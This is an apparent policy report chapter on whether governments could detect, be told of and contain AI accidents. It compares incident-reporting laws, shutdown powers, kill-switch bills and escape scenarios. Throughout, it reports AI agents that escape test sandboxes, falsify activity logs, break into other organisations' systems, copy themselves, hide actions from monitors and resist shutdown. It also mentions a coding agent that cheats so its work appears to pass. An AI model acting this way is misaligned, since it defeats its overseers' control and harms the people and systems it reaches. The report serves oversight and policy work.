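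Likelihood matters when a measure costs money, but officials may not need a precise figure. Suppose manual controls at the water company would cost £100,000 and prevent £10 million in damage if the agent failed. They are worth buying if the chance of needing them is above 1%, so officials don't have to decide whether it is 3% or 15%. The same controls would also help after a cyberattack or an ordinary software fault, so the 1% threshold applies to the chance that at least one of the three happens.

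A measure that only helps with loss of control is harder to justify. Suppose a specialist unit costs £50 million and would prevent £1 billion in damage. It would be worth its cost only if the chance of needing it exceeded 5%, which is in the middle of the rough range that the Stress Test supports. The uncertainty about likelihood could therefore change the decision, so ministers would have good reason to pay for better estimates before paying for the unit.

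Ministers cannot use vulnerability alone to divide a budget between AI accidents and floods, because a town may be highly vulnerable to both. They still need at least a rough idea of which is more likely. Manual controls protect only the organisation that has them, so if an AI agent keeps finding new targets, somebody still has to stop it.

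## Would a government learn of an AI accident in time?

Before officials can use a crisis plan, they have to learn that something is wrong and that an AI system is involved. River gauges and seismometers warn them of floods and earthquakes, but an AI accident may look like an ordinary fault. For example, if an AI agent started merging different patients' records at several hospitals, each hospital would see a few misfiled blood tests and call its software supplier. Only someone who heard from several of the hospitals could see that they had the same problem.

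Other accidents happen inside an AI company, and outsiders may never hear of them. According to California's complaint against OpenAI, the company had publicly disclosed only about a third of the incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing. In July 2026, KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* asked how often models had gone rogue at companies that decided not to mention it. Only OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed such failures by then, and Meta has since done so.

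A victim can also raise the alarm, as Hugging Face did days before OpenAI connected the break-in to its own tests. But a victim may not know whose AI system is responsible, or even that AI was involved. The developer is often better placed to know, and several governments have passed laws that require developers to report.

### What the laws require

California's law, known as SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to developers of frontier models, which it defines as general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. These developers have to report any "critical safety incident". The text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), part of an archive of AI legislation, lists four kinds:

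- Someone gains access to a model's weights, alters them or takes them, and this results in death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk comes true and causes harm.
- Loss of control of a model causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. Deception during a test that was meant to provoke it does not count.

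Only the last kind does not require harm. The law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve the model helping to make a weapon of mass destruction, evading control, or acting without meaningful human oversight in a way that amounts to a cyberattack or a serious crime such as murder or theft.

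This leaves out accidents in which an AI system does its job badly. If the hospital agent's merged records led to 60 deaths, SB 53 would probably not require the developer to report it. The agent would not have attacked anyone or evaded control, and the same mistake by a clerk would not be murder. Yet the experts in the Australian stress test thought unreliable agents were one of the most likely sources of harm.

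New York's RAISE Act uses the same four definitions. Governor Hochul signed amendments aligning the act with California's law on 27 March 2026, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* gives an effective date of 1 January 2027. Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1421* still showed that date in late October 2026, so New York developers do not yet have to report under the act. Illinois has also enacted a law with incident reporting, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

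The EU AI Act covers more kinds of harm. It defines a "serious incident" as one that leads to death or serious harm to someone's health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU laws protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. One death is enough, even if the model only made a mistake. Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models report to the EU's AI Office and can follow a voluntary code of practice to show that they comply with the Act. The deadlines and penalties in the table's last column come from *Simple summary of AI Safety laws* (Miller, Matilda and PauseAI UK, 2026), a briefing that campaigners wrote for British politicians.

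| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | EU AI Act and code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force in late 2026 | Yes | No, starts 1 January 2027 | Yes |
| Reportable event | Four kinds of critical safety incident | The same four kinds | Serious incident |
| Least harm that counts | One injury after loss of control or theft of weights; none for some kinds of deception | Same as California | One death, or serious harm to health, infrastructure, rights, property or the environment |
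| Deadline | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after the developer has reason to believe an incident occurred | 2 to 15 days, depending on the incident |
| Deadline if death or serious injury is imminent | 24 hours | 24 hours | No separate figure |
| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services; police or another suitable authority for 24-hour reports | An office in the Department of Financial Services; police or another suitable authority for 24-hour reports | AI Office |
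| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | €15 million or 3% of turnover |

The two American states can fine only developers with annual revenue above $500 million, so California's maximum fine is less than 0.2% of a developer's annual revenue. The EU's maximum, 3%, is more than 15 times that share.

The EU's wording is harder to apply than California's numerical thresholds. Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, point out that developers have no measurable standard for "serious harm to a person's health". It is also unclear whether a three-day power cut counts as "irreversible" after power is restored.

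### What developers have reported so far

The public does not know how many reports California has received. SB 53 exempts the reports from the state's public records law, and the Office of Emergency Services does not have to start publishing anonymised annual summaries until January 2027.

Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office, told a state hearing on 10 August that the Hugging Face break-in "did not meet the threshold" for mandatory reporting under SB 53, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. The law also did not cover the intrusions that Anthropic and Meta disclosed, or an incident in May in which OpenAI's agents hijacked a German website. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said it was unclear whether anyone was complying with the law.

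The European Commission sent questions to AI companies after the summer's incidents, which suggests that it had not learned everything it wanted to know from the companies' reports.

### An incident inside a company that harms nobody

Suppose a company is testing an unreleased model on programming tasks inside an isolated network. The model finds a flaw, reaches the internet and spends six hours on an outside server before an engineer stops it. It causes no damage or injuries.

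In California, only the deception category could apply. Even if the model had falsified its activity log, the incident would qualify only if this showed a materially increased risk of a catastrophe. The developer makes that judgement first, and it has a commercial interest in finding that it did not. New York's law would give the same result from 2027, with a shorter reporting deadline if the incident qualified.

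SB 53's exclusion for tests is narrower than KQED reports. KQED says the law expressly excludes the kind of test OpenAI was running when its agents escaped, but the law excludes deception only in an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior", and OpenAI's test was meant to measure hacking. METR later found that agents had faked parts of their own activity logs, but it published this after Snow had spoken. An official with that finding could have argued that the incident belonged in the law's deception category, though they would still have had to show an increased risk of catastrophe.

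The EU Act would not require a report either, because it requires one only when there is harm. But the code of practice sets a five-day deadline for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches, including a model copying its own weights to another computer. It is also unclear how far the Act applies to a research model that a company never puts on the market. The table shows how small changes to the case would affect the answer.

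| What the model does | California now, New York from 2027 | EU |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves the test network and harms nobody | No report | No report |
| Leaves and falsifies its logs | Report only if this shows a materially increased catastrophic risk | No report |
| Leaves and copies its weights to an outside server | No report, unless it also deceived the developer as above | Probably a report, if the developer follows the code |
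| Leaves and injures one person | Report | Report if the injury is serious and the Act covers the model |

California might still learn of the original case in two other ways. Large developers must send the Office a summary, normally every three months, of any assessment of catastrophic risks from using their own models internally. The escape could appear in one of these summaries, but probably too late for an emergency manager to act. Employees responsible for safety can also report a serious danger to the attorney general, and the law forbids their employer to retaliate.

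A broader definition would also need a shorter deadline. OpenAI's responders found the agents' message board on 27 June. If the company had been obliged to report it within 15 days, the deadline would have been 12 July, during the attack on Hugging Face. A 72-hour deadline would have been 30 June, 11 days before the attack began. Officials would still have had to recognise the message board as a warning.

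### Proposals for catching near misses

In *AIs' threat to national security can be countered through an incident regime*, Ortega (2025) proposes defining incidents without any threshold for harm. The proposal borrows from American rules for aviation, nuclear power and risky biological research. Before releasing a frontier model, a developer would have to write a "national security case", a structured argument that the model does not threaten national security. Each broad claim would rest on narrower claims backed by evidence.

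For example, a developer might claim that its model poses no unacceptable cyber threat. It might support this with a second claim, backed by test results, that the model cannot help a technically minded person with no security training find and exploit a weakness in a realistic system. Any event that weakens either claim counts as an incident. If an amateur used the model to get into a company's payroll system, the developer would have an incident to report even if the amateur took nothing.

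The developer would have to notify a government agency within 24 hours. The agency could coordinate emergency containment and then investigate the cause, with access to the model and the developer's documents. It could also require every relevant developer to fix the same weakness. The agency would thus both investigate and regulate, whereas in American aviation the National Transportation Safety Board investigates accidents and the Federal Aviation Administration makes the rules that follow.

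The main advantage of Ortega's approach is that a developer commits in advance to what will count as an incident. But a developer that claimed very little would have little to report, so the agency would have to require certain claims, and Ortega does not settle which threats those claims should cover. The proposal also applies only after public release. Ortega notes that developers could in principle write similar cases for internal use, which would matter a great deal because the incidents Narayan described to Parliament all began in testing or development.

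Gomez and colleagues drew up eight criteria for deciding which incidents should lead to an international response, and tried them on ten incidents. By these criteria, five incidents warranted escalation, two warranted a lower-level alert, and three warranted neither.

One criterion is a short list of events that always require escalation, even if nobody has been harmed: a model helping someone make a weapon of mass destruction, the theft of a model's weights, and a developer losing control of a model. The precedent is the World Health Organization's rule that countries must report even a single case of smallpox. Gomez and colleagues argue that such a rule makes sense when there is little time to intervene, the harm would probably be severe and irreversible, and nobody can see the whole chain of events. For instance, a developer may know that its model's weights have been stolen but not what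 the thief does with them.

Another criterion groups incidents that have the same root cause. SB 53 refers to harm from a "single incident" and gives no method for adding up related ones. If a model evaded control and seriously injured 12 people in each of six hospitals, the total would be 72, but a developer that treated each hospital separately would find every case below the threshold of 50. EU rules already require financial companies to combine related computer failures. Like China's guide for AI companies, those rules also use measurable triggers, such as more than 100,000 affected clients or more than 24 hours of disruption.

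The last criterion covers near misses that reveal a weakness other systems might have. In the trial, an exposed database on a platform for AI agents led to an alert, although it had done little harm. But an alleged plot to use the poison ricin, which Gomez and colleagues had included as a near miss, did not meet the criteria, so even a framework written to catch near misses can exclude an alarming one.

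Britain has only begun to consider the question. In October 2026 the Cabinet Office said the government would look at how to identify and report near misses, and how to learn from them quickly. It did not say who would have to report. The government may use the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill for this, but the hospitals and utilities that the bill is meant to protect could notice an AI agent only if it misbehaved on their own networks, so they could not know that one had escaped from a test in San Francisco. To learn of that, Britain would need to require developers, including foreign ones, to report it.

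### What happens after a report arrives

California's legislators wrote in SB 53 that incident reports would help the government "monitor, assess, and respond effectively". The matching sentence in New York's law has only "monitor effectively", which more accurately describes what both laws require officials to do.

California's Office of Emergency Services must review developers' reports and may pass them to the governor, the legislature, the federal government or other state agencies. The law sets no deadline for the review and does not require the Office to warn anyone or help contain an accident. The Office might well act anyway, since its job is managing disasters. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, treats sorting incident reports by importance as one of the design choices California still has to make. One of Ziosi's 12 co-authors has since joined the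 Office, which may help.

New York's reports will go to a department that normally oversees banks and insurers. It too must review them and may share them, taking into account how severe the incident is and whether the danger continues. The law also has a requirement very well suited to a crisis plan: each large developer must give the department the names and details of three contacts who will answer questions from the government. An official trying to find out who owned a rogue agent could start with these contacts, although the law does not require anyone to answer at night.

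As a regulator, the EU's AI Office can ask a developer to restrict or withdraw a model, but other authorities would have to look after any hospitals or power stations affected by an accident.

The American 24-hour reports could also cause confusion, because a developer sends them to whichever police force or safety agency seems appropriate. The duty officer who receives one may never have heard of a frontier model.

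An older American proposal, the Federation of American Scientists' *An Early Warning System for AI-Powered Threats to National Security*, more clearly separates the people who find a danger, the coordinators who sort reports and the defenders who can act on them. It deals with reports of dangerous capabilities, which may arrive before any incident. At the time, a Commerce Department bureau was receiving such reports under a presidential order, but it had neither the mandate nor the resources to coordinate a response. The Federation wanted a central office to pass each report to a lead agency for that type of threat, with a separate group for loss of control over AI. Threats to hundreds or thousands of lives would go to the president.

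The Future Society is working with federal and state officials to test how existing AI laws would hold up in a national security crisis. Such an exercise could begin with a developer's report arriving at 2 a.m. and measure how long it takes to reach someone who could act on it.

### Objections to wider reporting

Some officials and companies fear that broader rules would produce too many reports. A spokesperson for the Office of Emergency Services told Mission Local that SB 53 was not meant to force AI companies to report all their cyber incidents. Too many trivial reports could hide a serious one, but the numbers look manageable. If ten companies each reported 80 testing incidents a year, roughly the total in California's complaint against OpenAI, officials would receive 800 reports. The Federation estimated that an office handling between 100 and 1,000 capability reports a year would cost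 $8 million, or $10,000 per report if it received 800. Developers could also send short monthly lists of minor near misses and save immediate notice for events on an always-report list.

Companies also worry about trade secrets, and a detailed account of how an agent escaped could help attackers. California and New York keep incident reports out of public records for these reasons. But other developers and hospitals then cannot learn from the reports, and an anonymised annual summary may arrive too late to prevent a second accident. Officials could instead quickly circulate a technical warning that leaves out the company's name.

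Liability is a harder problem because, as Miller and colleagues note, incident reports could become evidence in civil or criminal cases. California gives developers 15 days to report an incident after they discover it, so a cautious lawyer might discourage engineers from looking too closely at a model's odd behaviour. New York's law makes this tactic a little harder, because its deadline also starts when the developer learns enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred.

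One option is to follow aviation, where international rules require investigators to examine near misses without assigning blame. The Federation suggested legal protections like those American companies had when they shared information about cyber threats. If governments limited such protection to near misses, companies would have less reason to hide them, and anyone injured by an AI accident could still sue.

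Some people doubt that such rules make anyone safer. In 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a stricter predecessor of SB 53, warning that it could give the public "a false sense of security". State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047, told Mission Local that the bill would have covered the Hugging Face incident. Newsom's warning applies at least as well to SB 53, because people may assume that a law on AI safety incidents would have required that incident to be reported.

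OpenAI had opposed SB 53, but after the hack it asked California to strengthen the law (Constantin, 2026). Its support does not show that stricter rules would be cheap for everyone, because a large developer can absorb the cost of reporting more easily than a small rival. It does weaken the claim that frontier developers could not operate under such rules.

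## Could a government contain an AI accident?

Reporting an accident quickly is of little use if nobody can stop the AI system. Governments do not run most of the models they worry about, so officials would have to work through developers, cloud companies and the organisations that use AI. These groups can restrict access to a model, return to an earlier version, isolate affected systems, suspend a service or cut off computing power.

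### What each response can do

Restricting access has been tried in practice, though over feared misuse rather than an accident. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using its two most capable models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Officials feared that people could bypass the models' safeguards and use the models for hacking. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company received the order at 5:21 p.m. and announced the same day that it was removing both models for everyone. Anthropic explained that it could not block only foreigners at short notice, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's briefing *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026).

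A developer can therefore very quickly withdraw a hosted model, meaning one that customers reach over the internet. But the government took two weeks to exempt some trusted partners, and the exemption covered only Mythos 5. Fable 5 returned on 1 July with a system for checking users' nationality, according to SC Magazine UK's *What US AI Restrictions Mean For UK Security Leaders*. A hospital that depended on Fable 5 would have gone without it for almost three weeks. The developer might have kept the hospital connected if it had already had a way to separate its customers.

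Withdrawing a model also stops everything built on it, and its users may not know which of their systems depend on it. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5* advised companies to check their internal tools, sales platforms and code-management systems for the model.

A developer cannot withdraw model weights that people have already downloaded or stolen, or copies that a model has made of itself. Lawfare, a publication on national security law, makes a similar point about AI chips, saying that policymakers may have no way to fix a mistake once the chips have been exported. If the developer is abroad and refuses to help, a government could ask internet providers to block the service at home. This would protect domestic users from a faulty chatbot, but the system would keep running elsewhere.

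Even a cooperative developer may struggle to find every copy of a model. After its security alert on 19 July, OpenAI took ten days to find the last version of the research model behind most of the Hugging Face attack, even though those copies were on computers it controlled.

Returning to an earlier version does less damage, if the fault is new. The developer can often do this within hours if it has kept the old version ready to run. But customers may rely on abilities that the older model lacks. *Anthropic Halts Access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5* describes how a reviewer at the technology site ServeTheHome had to stop a project during the June shutdown because Anthropic's older models were much less accurate at it. An earlier version may also have the same fault, and installing it does not cancel passwords that an agent has collected or remove instructions that the agent has left for other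 agents.

Organisations that use an AI system control their own networks, so they can isolate it without waiting for the developer, even if the model was openly released. A-Team Insight, a trade publication for financial technology, recommends "layered containment", in which staff cancel an agent's credentials, freeze its task queue and remove its access to tools while preserving the evidence. A prepared organisation could do much of this in minutes, but it would first need an inventory of its AI systems and a map of what depends on them. Without these, it might cut off a payment system while trying to stop a scheduling agent.

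Isolation is slow when thousands of organisations have to do it separately. It also comes too late if an agent has already moved to another network.

Suspending a service is narrower than withdrawing a model. If an AI agent gives patients the wrong appointment times, the hospital can turn off the booking service and still use the same model to read scans. Staff need to be able to take over the bookings, and a small clinic may no longer have enough receptionists to do this. Regulators can sometimes order a suspension, and under the EU AI Act, authorities can in certain circumstances order the withdrawal of a high-risk AI system. *Kill switches in artificial intelligence*, from the British industry group NEPIC, notes that the power to order a withdrawal is new and may run into problems of jurisdiction.

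The bluntest response is to cut off computing power. A cloud company can quickly close a customer's account or stop particular machines once it knows which ones to stop. If it does not know, officials might consider shutting down a whole data centre, which could also disconnect shops, council offices and the hospitals they are trying to protect. The shutdown would fail if the system had copies in another data centre, and even if a British minister turned off every data centre in the country, a model running in Texas would be unaffected.

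### Emergency powers in Britain

British ministers already have one very broad power. Under Part 2 of the Civil Contingencies Act 2004, the government can make emergency regulations, which are temporary laws that take effect before Parliament votes on them. The Act sets four main tests:

- An emergency has happened, is happening or is about to happen.
- The regulations are necessary to prevent, control or reduce some part of it.
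- The need is urgent.
- Existing laws would risk serious delay or might not be effective enough.

The Act defines an emergency as an event or situation that threatens serious damage to human welfare or the environment, or as war or terrorism that threatens serious damage to security. An accident is neither war nor terrorism, so it cannot meet the security part of the definition. It could still qualify by threatening serious damage to human welfare, which includes death, injury, damage to property, and disruption to energy, water, money, communications, transport or health services.

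An AI agent disconnecting power stations would probably meet all four tests. If the break-in at Hugging Face had happened in Britain, it probably would not have met them, because officials would have struggled to show that it threatened serious damage to anyone's welfare. The Act is therefore hardest to use early in an accident, when officials would have the best chance of containing it.

Once the tests are met, ministers can make regulations that do almost anything an Act of Parliament could do, including take or destroy property. They could order a British data centre to shut down. The regulations must be in proportion to the emergency. They lapse after seven days unless both Houses approve them, and after 30 days in any case, but ministers can make new ones if the emergency continues. The regulations cannot create an offence punishable by more than three months in prison, and that penalty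 is unlikely to deter a company with no staff in the country.

No government has used these powers, according to Mason's *When war comes home*, so ministers would be trying them for the first time during an unfamiliar kind of accident. Mason's *Designing the 21st Century Wartime State* adds that many people consider them inadequate for a war. A coming review of the Act gives the government an opportunity to revise the powers, and the Cabinet Office reported in July 2026 that it had asked for views on the review.

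The Centre for Long-Term Resilience finds the British government's powers insufficient for any kind of AI emergency. Gevao's summary quotes the Centre's 2025 report, which says the government "does not have the necessary powers to intervene in a crisis". It also calls current safeguards fragile because they rely on AI companies' voluntary commitments. The Centre wants ministers to be able to demand information from AI companies, direct their actions, and restrict access to their models if necessary. Its director of AI policy told TIME that the government might need to act within hours and should not rely on laws written 20 or 50 years ago for other purposes.

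The Centre's case is strongest for a power to demand information. Emergency regulations could in theory compel a company to say which hospitals use its model, but officials may need to know this before they can tell whether there is an emergency. A standing power to require an answer would solve this. The power to restrict access adds less to what the Act already allows, though it would save ministers from having to draft a new law at short notice.

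Labour MP Alex Sobel has proposed a blunter measure, an amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill that would allow "last-resort powers" to shut down data centres or the AI systems they run (ControlAI, *Alex Sobel's amendment*). Computer Weekly reported that the government had not endorsed his amendment. Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat, proposed similar powers in the Lords. In September the government declined to support Sobel's separate bill to ban superintelligent AI but said it was exploring narrower measures (Figueiredo, 2026, in *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI*).

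Under Sobel's amendment, as NEPIC describes it, ministers would need reasonable grounds to believe that the technology "has been compromised" and is likely to disrupt critical infrastructure on a large scale or harm human life. If "compromised" means hacked, an AI system that misbehaves on its own might not qualify. A test based on what the system is doing would work better for accidents. ITPro's *An AI kill switch 'only solves half the problem' with national security* reports another objection, that British firms would still rely too heavily on foreign technology.

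### The American kill switch bill

Two days after OpenAI admitted responsibility for the Hugging Face break-in, Democrat Ted Lieu and Republican Nathaniel Moran introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (H.R. 9917, 2026) in the House of Representatives. The bill would require large AI companies to keep the technical ability to stop their models and would let the Department of Homeland Security order them to use it.

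It would apply to an AI system only if developing the system took more than $100 million of computing, the company offers it to others over the internet or in a similar way, and the company earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. The department could update these definitions every year.

Each company would have to be able to cut off individual users, end all access, stop the model from running and shut it down completely. When writing the detailed rules, the department would also have to consider milder steps, such as slowing the model, disabling one of its abilities, or moving the services that depend on it to a backup. It would also have to consider whether a measure could disrupt critical infrastructure.

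The department could issue an order only after deciding that a "covered incident" had occurred. There are four kinds:

- An AI system sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down.
- It does something its developer or operator did not intend, and this kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage.
- It hides an ability, an intention or an action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
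- It pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, which the bill calls a loss-of-control scenario.

Only the second kind requires harm, so officials could often act before anyone was hurt. But incidents during structured testing do not count, and this exclusion matters a lot in practice.

| Case | Could the department order a shutdown? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| A widely sold model makes errors that kill 12 patients | Yes | The harm is unintended and passes the threshold of ten deaths |
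| The same errors kill four patients and cost $20 million | Doubtful | Both figures are too low, and doing a task badly is not clearly the same as pursuing another goal |
| A widely sold model hides its actions from its monitors but harms nobody | Yes | Concealment counts without harm |
| An unreleased model escapes during a test | Probably not | The bill excludes testing and covers only systems offered to others |
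| A model runs on thousands of private computers after people download it | Only for the developer's own service | The developer cannot turn off the other copies |

*Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026) points out that the fourth case closely resembles the break-in that prompted the bill. The bill sensibly excludes testing, because developers need to find out whether a model will resist shutdown without setting off an emergency each time. A government lawyer could argue that a test ends when agents leave the controlled environment. The bill's definition of "red-teaming", or adversarial testing, supports this argument, but the bill also excludes "other structured testing", which it does not define. Congress could fix this by excluding only what happens inside the test environment and extending the bill to unreleased models.

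The bill's definition of loss of control is also too broad because it includes minor incidents. A coding agent that cheats to make its software appear to work is arguably pursuing an unintended goal, but the Department of Homeland Security doesn't need to intervene. To limit the response in such cases, the bill relies on a requirement that any order be proportionate to the incident.

Companies would have 15 days to report an incident, so the department might need another way to learn of a fast accident. A company that received an order would have to preserve the model's weights and records, notify users as far as practicable, and confirm that it had complied. Defying an order could cost the company up to $20 million a day.

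In late November the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu, whom House Democrats had just elected to their fourth most senior post, wanted Congress to pass it before the session ended in early January. If it doesn't pass by then, a member will have to reintroduce it. A competing bill, the FRONTIER Act, also contains an emergency power, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong. Lieu and the FRONTIER Act's sponsors have disagreed over how far federal rules should replace state ones, which could delay both bills.

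### Extending Australia's infrastructure law

Australia might not need a new law to contain an AI accident. Its Security of Critical Infrastructure Act 2018 already allows the government, in a serious incident, to demand information from the operators of essential assets, such as power stations and some data centres, and to direct them to act. Ministers can use the strongest powers only as a last resort, for instance when an operator is unwilling or unable to deal with the problem.

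Grundy and Sadler argue in The Strategist that the Act does not treat advanced AI computing and the running of models as a separate source of risk. If the review they propose brought computing providers and other essential AI operators under the Act, these companies would have to manage their risks, share information and, where relevant, accept emergency help or direction from the government.

Extending the law would help most if a rogue agent were running in a Sydney data centre, because officials would know the operator and could order it to isolate the agent's machines. It would help much less with an agent running in California, like the one that got into Australia's Medicare statistics portal. Australia would then need help from OpenAI or the American government, so the direct lines to Washington that Grundy and Sadler propose may help more than the legal change.

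### The case against emergency powers

Lieu compares an AI kill switch to those on jet skis and subway trains (Lieu, 2026, in *AI is already too powerful*). But stopping a popular AI model could affect thousands of hospitals and companies that did nothing wrong, while stopping a jet ski affects only the people on it. The June order was a warning of how a government might misuse the power or use it by mistake.

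Anthropic said officials had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow way around Fable 5's safeguards. It also said it had reviewed a demonstration and found that other public models could discover the same minor software flaws. The company had a commercial interest in making these claims, but the government did not publish its evidence, so outsiders could not easily tell whether the order had prevented anything.

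The legal basis was also uncertain. The Commerce Department used export law, which normally applies to goods, software and technical information that leave the country. Mayer Brown explains that the department had never treated an AI model itself as a controlled technology, and had said in published opinions that remote use of cloud software was not an export. One customer with employees in Canada sued. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* notes that the secrecy led some people to suspect the government of targeting Anthropic, which was already in a dispute with the Pentagon.

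The order also gave officials bargaining power. When the department lifted it on 30 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said Anthropic had agreed to work with the government on protocols and releases for future models. AEI's *The Mythos Moment and the Reordering of AI Governance* says the department "strong-armed" the company. The method is worrying even if the result is good, because a president could use it to punish a company for its politics.

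Foreign users had no say. Nadia Kadhim of Aithos, a European AI research nonprofit, told CX Today that hospitals, energy companies and banks could lose services "without proper notice, the right to information or the right to appeal".

These objections are more to a badly designed power than to the government having one. Lieu uses the same episode to argue for his bill, because Washington had to improvise and had no option between doing nothing and a worldwide shutdown. Anthropic also says the government should be able to block unsafe models, through a process that is transparent, fair and "grounded in technical facts". Transformer's commentary *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer* calls the shutdown reckless, but also complains that there were no rules for turning off such a model.

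The bill contains several safeguards. The department would have to consult the Commerce Department and the Director of National Intelligence, check that the company had complied, and report the incident to Congress. A company would have 48 hours to ask the department to reconsider, and the department would have five days to answer. But the order would stay in force during that time, a request left unanswered would count as refused, and a court hearing an appeal would have no deadline to rule. A mistaken shutdown could easily last more than a week. Congress could require a judge to review each order within two or three days, or make every order expire after 72 hours unless officials renewed it with written reasons.

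Milder measures are the other main protection against error. Suppose officials think an AI agent might cause £5 billion of damage. Withdrawing it everywhere would cost £300 million and prevent 80% of the damage. Removing only its permission to change records would cost £20 million and prevent half. The narrow measure is worth its cost if the chance of the accident is above 0.8%, but full withdrawal is the better choice only if that chance is above about 19%. Officials will seldom be that sure in the first hours, so they should usually start with the narrow measure and prepare for full withdrawal, unless waiting would let the agent escape.

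### Finding people who understand the system

Even a minister with every legal power would need someone to explain what an order would do. *Building AI Surge Capacity* (2025), a study from LawAI, a research institute on AI and law, found that the US government could not bring in outside AI specialists fast enough in a national security crisis. Even its faster hiring methods routinely take three to six months, while a crisis might require specialists within days or weeks.

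The study examined three promising hiring routes, each with a drawback. The first lets the government share costs with a specialist's employer but excludes for-profit companies, which employ many of the specialists the government would need. The second covers those specialists but forbids them to do work that regular staff already do. The third allows more flexibility in the work but no cost sharing, so a specialist might have to take a large pay cut.

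Getting a security clearance takes even longer, usually several months for a Secret clearance and sometimes more than a year for the highest levels. Many AI experts in the United States are not citizens and cannot get one. Others own shares in AI companies, which creates a conflict of interest, and few would sell their shares for a few weeks of government work.

LawAI recommends six remedies:

- Agencies list the AI security experts they already employ.
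- The government creates a national reserve of experts from companies, universities and nonprofits, with clearances and regular joint exercises.
- Agencies put crisis clauses in their contracts and keep some experts on retainer.
- Congress or the government's personnel office creates a faster way to hire from private companies.
- Agencies speed up clearances and reconsider their rules on past drug use.
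- Agencies train or recruit hiring managers who can recognise AI expertise.

LawAI thinks only the reserve might be enough on its own. Its members would have protections like those of military reservists and would return to their normal jobs after serving, so the government would not have to match technology companies' salaries all year. But an AI company may need its experts most during the same crisis for which the government calls them up.

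The shortage may matter less in an accident than in an attack. The developer usually wants the accident to stop and can lend its engineers without the government hiring them. Some accidents, such as a hospital's misfiled blood tests, also involve no state secrets, and officials could save months by keeping as much of the response as possible unclassified. They would still need a few independent experts, because a company may be wrong about its own model or slow to admit a fault. OpenAI's security team took weeks to understand what the company's agents were doing, even though it had all the records.

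### What exercises have tested

The two American exercises on AI in 2024 led to a guide to sharing information about cyber incidents. The guide is useful, but it doesn't cover how to stop a model.

Britain's pandemic exercise, PEGASUS, is a better model for a large rehearsal. According to the Cabinet Office, it ran over three core days and involved government departments, the devolved governments, local resilience forums, businesses and charities. Its early findings contributed to a new pandemic strategy in March 2026. The government has also assessed whether local areas could cope with cyber incidents, power cuts and water shortages. Those assessments would help with the effects of an AI accident, but they do not show whether anyone could reach the developer.

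Several proposals would add the missing preparations. Somani and colleagues want developers to hold escalation drills, and Grundy and Sadler want Australia's emergency agency to rehearse an AI incident that spreads across several sectors. According to TechRound, Sobel's amendment would require data centre operators to hold emergency exercises and install systems that let them obey a shutdown order.

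The June shutdown was an unplanned exercise, and it taught more than most tabletop discussions could. The company withdrew its model on the day it received the order but needed weeks to let selected users back in. A planned exercise could look for similar surprises with much less disruption. For example, one hospital could turn off its AI agent for an eight-hour shift, with extra staff on hand, while officials try to find every other service that uses the same model. They would measure how long it took to reach an engineer, how many services they missed, and when the hospital's staff fell behind. In a discussion alone, participants would probably assume that backups such as paper forms were still available.

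### If the worst happened

A sceptic could accept all of this and still argue that governments should devote all their effort to prevention. The accidents that frighten people most involve an AI system that can outthink its operators, copy itself and resist being switched off. If a system did all three well enough, a contact list and an emergency law would be useless.

Somani and colleagues give the sceptic some support. They consider ordinary cyber defences, such as firewalls and malware detection, essential but possibly insufficient against a loss of control. Containing one requires, in their view, technical advances that researchers have not yet made, and an emergency plan cannot supply those advances.

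Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) at Apollo Research distinguished three degrees of loss of control. The objection clearly holds only for strict loss of control, which is permanent by definition. The dispute is about bounded loss of control, which people can contain, though with difficulty and perhaps heavy losses.

In the first hours, nobody may know which kind they are facing. The researchers warn that their boundaries are not exact. The outcome may also depend on how quickly people respond. Suppose a model copies itself to one outside computer and the number of copies doubles every six hours. There are 16 copies after a day and 4,096 after three. If responders then remove 99% of them, about 41 remain, and these can grow back to 4,096 in less than two days. Removing the 16 copies on the first day might take a few phone calls to cloud companies, while removing all 4,096 would require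 almost perfect cooperation between governments and companies in many countries.

The doubling time is invented, and real copies would run short of computers or money at some point. METR judged in early 2026 that agents inside leading AI companies could not yet keep such copies running against determined opposition. While that remains true, a quick response has a good chance of working. The same plan will be less effective against more capable systems unless containment methods also improve.

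Some of the most useful preparation happens before an agent escapes. Stix and colleagues recommend limiting where organisations use an AI system, which tools it can reach and what it is permitted to do. A water company, for example, might let its agent read every sensor but not open any valves. Organisations can set these limits without knowing whether the agent has dangerous aims. The limits would also reduce the damage from "pure malfunctions", which the researchers think could occur even if developers learned to give AI systems the right goals.

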